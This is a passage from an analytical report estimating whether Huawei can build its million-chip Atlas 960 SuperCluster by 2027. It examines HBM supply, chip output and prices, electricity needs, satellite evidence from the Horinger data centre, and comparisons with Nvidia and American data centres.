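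Most of that memory was also too slow for the 960DT. The 910C gets about 0.4 TB/s from each of its eight stacks. The 960DT would need 0.8 TB/s from each of twelve stacks, or 1.2 TB/s from each of eight, to reach its planned 9.6 TB/s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, mostly on more 910Cs.

New supply would have to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the two will supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips in the 96 GB version. That comes to 23 PB, about a twelfth of what one SuperCluster needs.

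Output is growing fast. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers a month CXMT devotes to HBM:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between the start of an HBM wafer and a finished chip, so chips finished in 2027 would use wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If, as Epoch AI also assumes, CXMT expands steadily and Huawei's share of its HBM slips from 75% to 70%, Huawei would get roughly 70 to 90 PB of memory, three to four times as much as in 2026. That would be enough for 240,000 to 310,000 Ascend 960s if yields stay the same. Even if each wafer gave 50% more usable memory, Huawei could make fewer than half a million Ascend 960s, and it would have no memory left for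 its other chips.

In Epoch AI's own model, which does include better yields, Huawei reaches the necessary scale a year later. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce computing power equal to about one million Nvidia H100s in 2028. The H100, a 2022 chip, has almost the same FP8 rating as the Ascend 960, so on this estimate a single SuperCluster would use roughly all the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM that year.

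Huawei has three ways to narrow the gap, each with a drawback:

- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI guesses that smuggled HBM will supply about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, or nearly 8 PB. Covering a shortfall of 200 PB would take about 26 times as much. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe one earlier route, in which a company attached Samsung memory to a cheap processor die with weak solder, shipped the package to China legally, and left the buyer to remove the memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believed that this route had closed by September 2025.
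- **Less memory per chip.** Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB. A similar cut would give the 960DT 192 GB and lower the total to 192 PB, still at least twice the estimated supply for 2027. Each chip would then hold a smaller part of a model.
- **Slower memory.** Ordinary memory is easier to get but delivers data more slowly. It suits the reading of prompts better than training, and the published roadmap gives no sign that Huawei plans to use it in the 960DT.

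### Who makes Huawei's own HBM?

Huawei says it has developed two types of HBM, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. It has not explained where or how they are made, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Tom's Hardware named CXMT as Huawei's partner. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its HBM without a named supplier and that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

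Epoch AI thinks HiBL, one of the two types, is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, than to standard HBM. The 950PR, which uses HiBL, has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and in a purported photograph its memory sits too far from the processor dies for HBM. If so, large shipments of the 950PR are little evidence of China's ability to make the faster memory that a training cluster needs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, written after the 2025 announcement, noted that Huawei had not confirmed which memory the 960 would use.

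*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic and puts China only one generation behind in HBM. In its timeline, CXMT ships the equivalent of HBM3E during 2026, with HBM4 to follow in 2027. The South Korean company SK Hynix sold HBM3E in volume in 2024. But Wang and colleagues found from CXMT's stock market listing filings that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025 and that HBM still contributed very little in 2026. Futurum could still be right about the technology if CXMT is shipping only small quantities of HBM.

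The optimists' better argument is that CXMT has plenty of wafers. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 350,000 a month by the end of 2026, with fewer than one in eleven going to HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of CXMT's capacity. But CXMT would need more equipment to convert its lines, and it has little commercial reason to hurry, because the memory shortage has made ordinary memory more profitable than HBM. The Chinese government could push it to switch anyway, but Wang and colleagues' forecast already allows for some government pressure, and the optimists would need the 2027 supply to exceed that forecast.

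### How many chips does Huawei make?

Huawei does not publish its total output, and outside estimates vary widely. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues considered that figure far too low and estimated 805,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that all Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips, a total that fits the higher estimate better.

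| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM | none |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025, "very aggressive" case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | no total |

Epoch AI's total for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. A million-chip training cluster would need more than three times Huawei's estimated 2026 output of the 950DT, the closest current equivalent. Half of the total is the 950PR, which apparently needs no HBM, so Huawei would make about 750,000 chips with HBM. That is below the ceiling of one million that Patel and colleagues forecast, although the new total is above it.

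In the Council on Foreign Relations' generous upper case for 2027, Huawei would make four million chips, and one SuperCluster would take a quarter of them. If output instead doubled again from Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, to three million, the cluster would take a third. Either share might be feasible if every Ascend chip were a 960DT, but many will be other models.

The sceptics mostly ask whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, which is a different question. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce only 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, even in the council's aggressive case. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, puts 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips at under 1% of its American competitors' output. A company that far behind could still build one very large cluster if it gave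 that cluster priority over everything else.

Part of the sceptics' case is also out of date. The speaker in ChinaTalk's interview expected China to have no chip as good as the H100 until the fourth quarter of 2027, but Huawei now plans to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of that year. The investment research firm Bernstein, as cited in Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand*, forecasts that China's supply of AI chips could exceed its demand by 2028. However, an earlier chip design doesn't mean the memory will be available earlier, and a surplus in 2028 would come too late for Huawei's original date.

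### What the 2026 shortage shows

Huawei's customers are already short of chips. In late August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the older chip was no longer available. On 17 September, Xu said that Huawei could not fully meet domestic demand and would not yet expand abroad on a large scale, according to *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

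Prices have risen as well. Reuters reported on 10 September, citing people familiar with the matter:

| Chip | Earlier price per card | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 20% to 50% increase since July | above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) |
| 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | above 80,000 yuan |
| 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | above 110,000 yuan |

Reuters attributes the price increases to the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies often buy on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR contains no HBM, this cannot be the whole explanation, because that chip's price also rose by a third. Ordinary memory has also become much more expensive, and strong demand lets Huawei charge more.

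A shortage shows that customers want more chips than Huawei can supply at the going price. It does not show how many Huawei makes, since a company can sell out of 500,000 chips or two million. Revenue is a better clue. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At January prices, Epoch AI's estimates for the 950PR and 910C would bring in:

(750,000 × 60,000 yuan) + (430,000 × 90,000 yuan) ≈ 84 billion yuan ≈ $12.5 billion

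The match is close, and leaving out the 950DT makes sense because Huawei did not expect to supply it in volume until around the end of the year. The check is rough because large customers may pay less and Huawei also sells complete systems, but it supports an output of around a million chips in 2026 and makes a much higher figure unlikely.

At the 950DT's current price, a million chips would cost about $37 billion, three times that expected revenue, not counting the network or the buildings. Huawei would also have to withhold those chips from companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Reuters' sources, Huawei is ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier. ByteDance is already taking chips that a smaller chipmaker had reserved for itself.

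## How much electricity would it need, and how would it compare with American systems?

A million Ascend 960 chips would probably need between 1.7 and 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, including cooling. China generates far more than that, but delivering enough power to one site by the end of 2027 would be hard. At its peak, the SuperCluster would use about as much power as the largest American AI data centre already had in November 2026.

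### Estimating the power

Huawei has not published a power figure for the Ascend 960 or its SuperPoD. In 2025, Xu gave the SuperPoD's chip count, cabinets and floor area, but no wattage. Even for the older 950DT, the comparison table in TechRadar's *Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD vs Nvidia DGX SuperPOD* lists the power as "Not specified". An estimate therefore has to start from other systems:

total power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of processors and network × overhead for cooling

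The best-documented system is CloudMatrix384. SemiAnalysis puts its total power draw at 559 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 1.46 kW for each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips, including networking and storage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page about one of Huawei's sites, projects that a building with about 76,000 950DT chips would use 135 MW, or 1.78 kW per chip.

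The Ascend 960's power draw could be well above these figures or close to them. If Huawei doubles the 950's silicon on the same manufacturing process and runs it at the same speed, power should roughly double too. But four 400 mm² dies would contain only about a fifth more silicon than the 910C, so a draw near 1.46 kW is also possible. The table adds an assumed 20% for cooling and power conversion.

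| Assumption for the Ascend 960 | Power per chip | One million chips | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the 910C | 1.46 kW | 1.46 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Midpoint | 2.5 kW | 2.5 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Twice the 950DT | 3.55 kW | 3.55 GW | 4.3 GW |

Huawei's cabinet designs provide a rough check on the estimated range. A Huawei design manual covers data centres with 50, 70 or 132 kW per rack. The 2025 SuperPoD design put 88 chips in each compute cabinet, so a 132 kW cabinet would allow 1.5 kW per chip. At the midpoint of the range, about 2.5 kW per chip, the same cabinet would need about 220 kW. The lower half of the range is therefore easier to fit into equipment Huawei already describes, though the company could design a cabinet that supplies more power or put fewer chips in each.

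### Where the energy goes

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the small capacitance of the transistor and its wires, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Newer process nodes shrink the transistors and shorten the wires, and some also lower the voltage, so each operation uses less energy. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The 960 will probably use the same SMIC process as the 950, so each operation would use about the same amount of energy on both.

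Long links between chips also increase electricity use. An optical connection uses energy to convert signals, and its laser draws power even when little data is flowing. CloudMatrix384 has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, while Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its GB200 NVL72 cabinet with copper. A larger SuperPoD also needs more switches. Huawei needs these links because its chips are weaker, so the older manufacturing process increases the electricity used by both the chips and the connections between them.

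Huawei says its Hi-ONE optical engines recover part of this by saving more than 550 kW in a 4,096-chip SuperPoD, or about 134 W per chip. Across 245 SuperPoDs, the saving would be about 135 MW, or 5% of the midpoint estimate. Leiphone's *5500颗光引擎如何撑起4096卡超节点* notes that Huawei has not said how the 5,500 engines connect into the SuperPoD, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

For the systems on sale in 2025, Tom's Hardware lists 1.87 W per TFLOPS (10^12 operations a second) for Huawei's CloudMatrix384 and 0.81 W for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, both in the 16-bit BF16 format. Huawei's system therefore needed 2.3 times as much power for the same peak speed.

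The gap could be larger for the Ascend 960. Nvidia's B200, the chip in the GB200 system, reaches about 5 PFLOPS in FP8, so about 400,000 of them would match the SuperCluster's 2 ZFLOPS. At 2 kW each, they would use 0.8 GW before cooling, compared with 1.46 to 3.55 GW for Huawei's system. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the B200's generation.

### Does abundant electricity make up for this?

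Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They pointed out that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Yew and Wen (2026) likewise write in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's power buildout could help it narrow the gap in AI.

On cost, the argument holds up well. At the midpoint, the SuperCluster would use about 26 TWh a year if it ran constantly:

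3.0 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 26 TWh

The cluster would use around a quarter of one percent of the more than 10,000 TWh China generates each year. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $56 per MWh in some Chinese regions in 2025, which would make the annual bill about $1.5 billion. Running the 400,000 B200s would cost about $0.5 billion a year at that price. Huawei's lower efficiency would cost a buyer roughly $1 billion a year, on top of chips worth about $37 billion at the 950DT's current price. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips would probably accept the extra cost.

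A data centre can use the country's electricity only if the local grid can deliver it. A site drawing 3 GW needs high-voltage lines and substations sized for that load, a power supply that continues through windless nights, and cooling equipment that can remove nearly all of that energy as heat.

Existing sites are much smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has four buildings suited to AI, which together can supply 286 MW to computing equipment. A million chips would fill about 20 buildings of the same average capacity in the low case, 35 at the midpoint and 50 in the high case. Epoch AI mentions one report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but the plan is unconfirmed, and by August 2026 only one new building was under construction.

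Another campus in the region, possibly used by ByteDance, is expanding faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 221 MW of computing equipment now and will reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. The campus is part of a 10 GW project. If VNET, the data centre operator, keeps to that schedule, it will show that Chinese builders can add hundreds of megawatts in a year. But 700 MW is less than half of what the SuperCluster would need in the low case.

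Construction time is also a constraint. Epoch AI finds that Horinger's buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. Even at the Wuhu pace, a site had to be under construction by the end of June 2026 to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. A buyer could instead spread the chips over several sites that already have power, because some training traffic can travel between data halls. That would ease the grid problem but make the network harder to run.

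Floor space is less of an obstacle, although support buildings would add to the 143,000 square metres of the 2025 design. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei's figure of 64,000 square metres for the smaller Atlas 950 SuperCluster probably excludes the power rooms, cooling towers, batteries and offices. Huawei could stack the halls, as it does in Horinger's three-storey buildings, but this would not reduce the power or cooling they need.

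### What satellites show at Horinger

Horinger also gives the best public evidence of how much computing power Huawei has put in one place. The Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated the amount from commercial satellite images.

They identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the power of the equipment inside. They excluded the campus's northern zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. To see which of the other buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking a picture. Three of the four buildings were running, and the fourth was due to start by December.

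The images cannot show which chips are inside Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

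Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power, so the uncertainty does not affect the comparison much. Horinger is also not an unusually weak example, since the VNET campus, which Epoch AI rates at 123,000 H100-equivalents, would have about 11% of Colossus 2's computing power.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports plans for a larger Huawei system, citing people familiar with the project. It would have at least 160,000 950DT chips at one data centre and provide about 0.16 ZFLOPS in FP8, similar to Horinger's current capacity and 8% of the Atlas 960 target.

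### Huawei's comparisons with Nvidia and xAI

In 2025, Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of Nvidia's planned NVL144. He said it would beat even the NVL576, which Nvidia then planned for 2027. Epoch AI reports that the NVL576 has since been delayed to 2028.

The comparison favors Huawei because it sets 160 Huawei cabinets against one from Nvidia. According to Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, Huawei needs 160 cabinets to reach 16 EFLOPS in FP4, while Nvidia reaches 18 EFLOPS with five. A customer who wants more computing power can buy more Nvidia cabinets. A large SuperPoD has an advantage when a job needs thousands of closely linked chips, but its total computing power mainly reflects how many cabinets Huawei counts as one system.

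Chip counts are also misleading, because a company with better chips needs fewer of them for the same computing power. Notebookcheck gives the NVL144's peak as 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8, so about 1,670 of these cabinets would provide 2 ZFLOPS. Huawei's 2025 design uses 14,300 cabinets to reach that figure. The "144" in Nvidia's name counts dies, and each package holds two, so the 1,670 cabinets would contain about 120,000 packaged chips, compared with Huawei's million.

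TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* reports that Xu also said Huawei's SuperClusters would surpass Colossus, xAI's first large data centre and now part of SpaceX. According to Notebookcheck, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have 2.5 times as many chips as Colossus and 1.3 times the computing power. The chip ratio implies that Colossus has about 210,000 chips, close to the 200,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists for February 2025. By June of that year, three months before the speech, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic had already reached 300,000.

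### The same precision, counted the same way

Peak figures for different systems are often calculated differently. Notebookcheck reports a peak of 2.4 ZFLOPS in FP4 for Oracle's cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200s, compared with Huawei's 2 ZFLOPS in FP8. Oracle's figure works out to 18.3 PFLOPS per chip, but a B200 that reaches 2.5 PFLOPS in BF16 should reach only about 10 in FP4, since halving the number of bits doubles the rate.

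The rest comes from sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip calculations involving zeros if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which doubles the advertised rate. Most training runs use dense arithmetic and don't get this speedup. Without sparsity, Oracle's cluster has about 1.2 ZFLOPS in FP4 and 0.6 in FP8. Huawei's target is more than three times as high in either format, assuming Huawei quotes dense rates, as its chip specifications suggest.

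Huawei's own numbers can cause the same confusion. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives 120 EFLOPS for a 15,488-chip system, twice Xu's FP4 figure from 2025. The higher figure probably assumes the 960PR, whose planned FP4 rate doubled to 8 PFLOPS, since 15,488 of those chips would provide 124 EFLOPS. It can't be used to infer the FP8 rate of a training cluster built from the 960DT.

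In dense 8-bit operations, the main systems compare as follows:

| System | Status | Peak, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | running, November 2026 | 0.16 ZFLOPS |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | target for Q4 2026 | 0.52 ZFLOPS |
| Oracle, 131,072 B200s | advertised size | about 0.6 ZFLOPS |
| Colossus 2 | running, November 2026 | about 2.2 ZFLOPS |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | target for Q4 2027 | 2 ZFLOPS |

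The Colossus 2 figure is 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, so it has the same wide uncertainty. It also covers a whole data centre, whose owner may divide the chips among several jobs, whereas Huawei describes a single system.

American companies will keep building in the meantime. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued from Colossus 2's present size, the largest data centre would have roughly 7 to 9 ZFLOPS in the fourth quarter of 2027, about four times Huawei's target. Slower growth would narrow the gap, but the Atlas 960 SuperCluster would match the largest data centre only if there were no growth at all.
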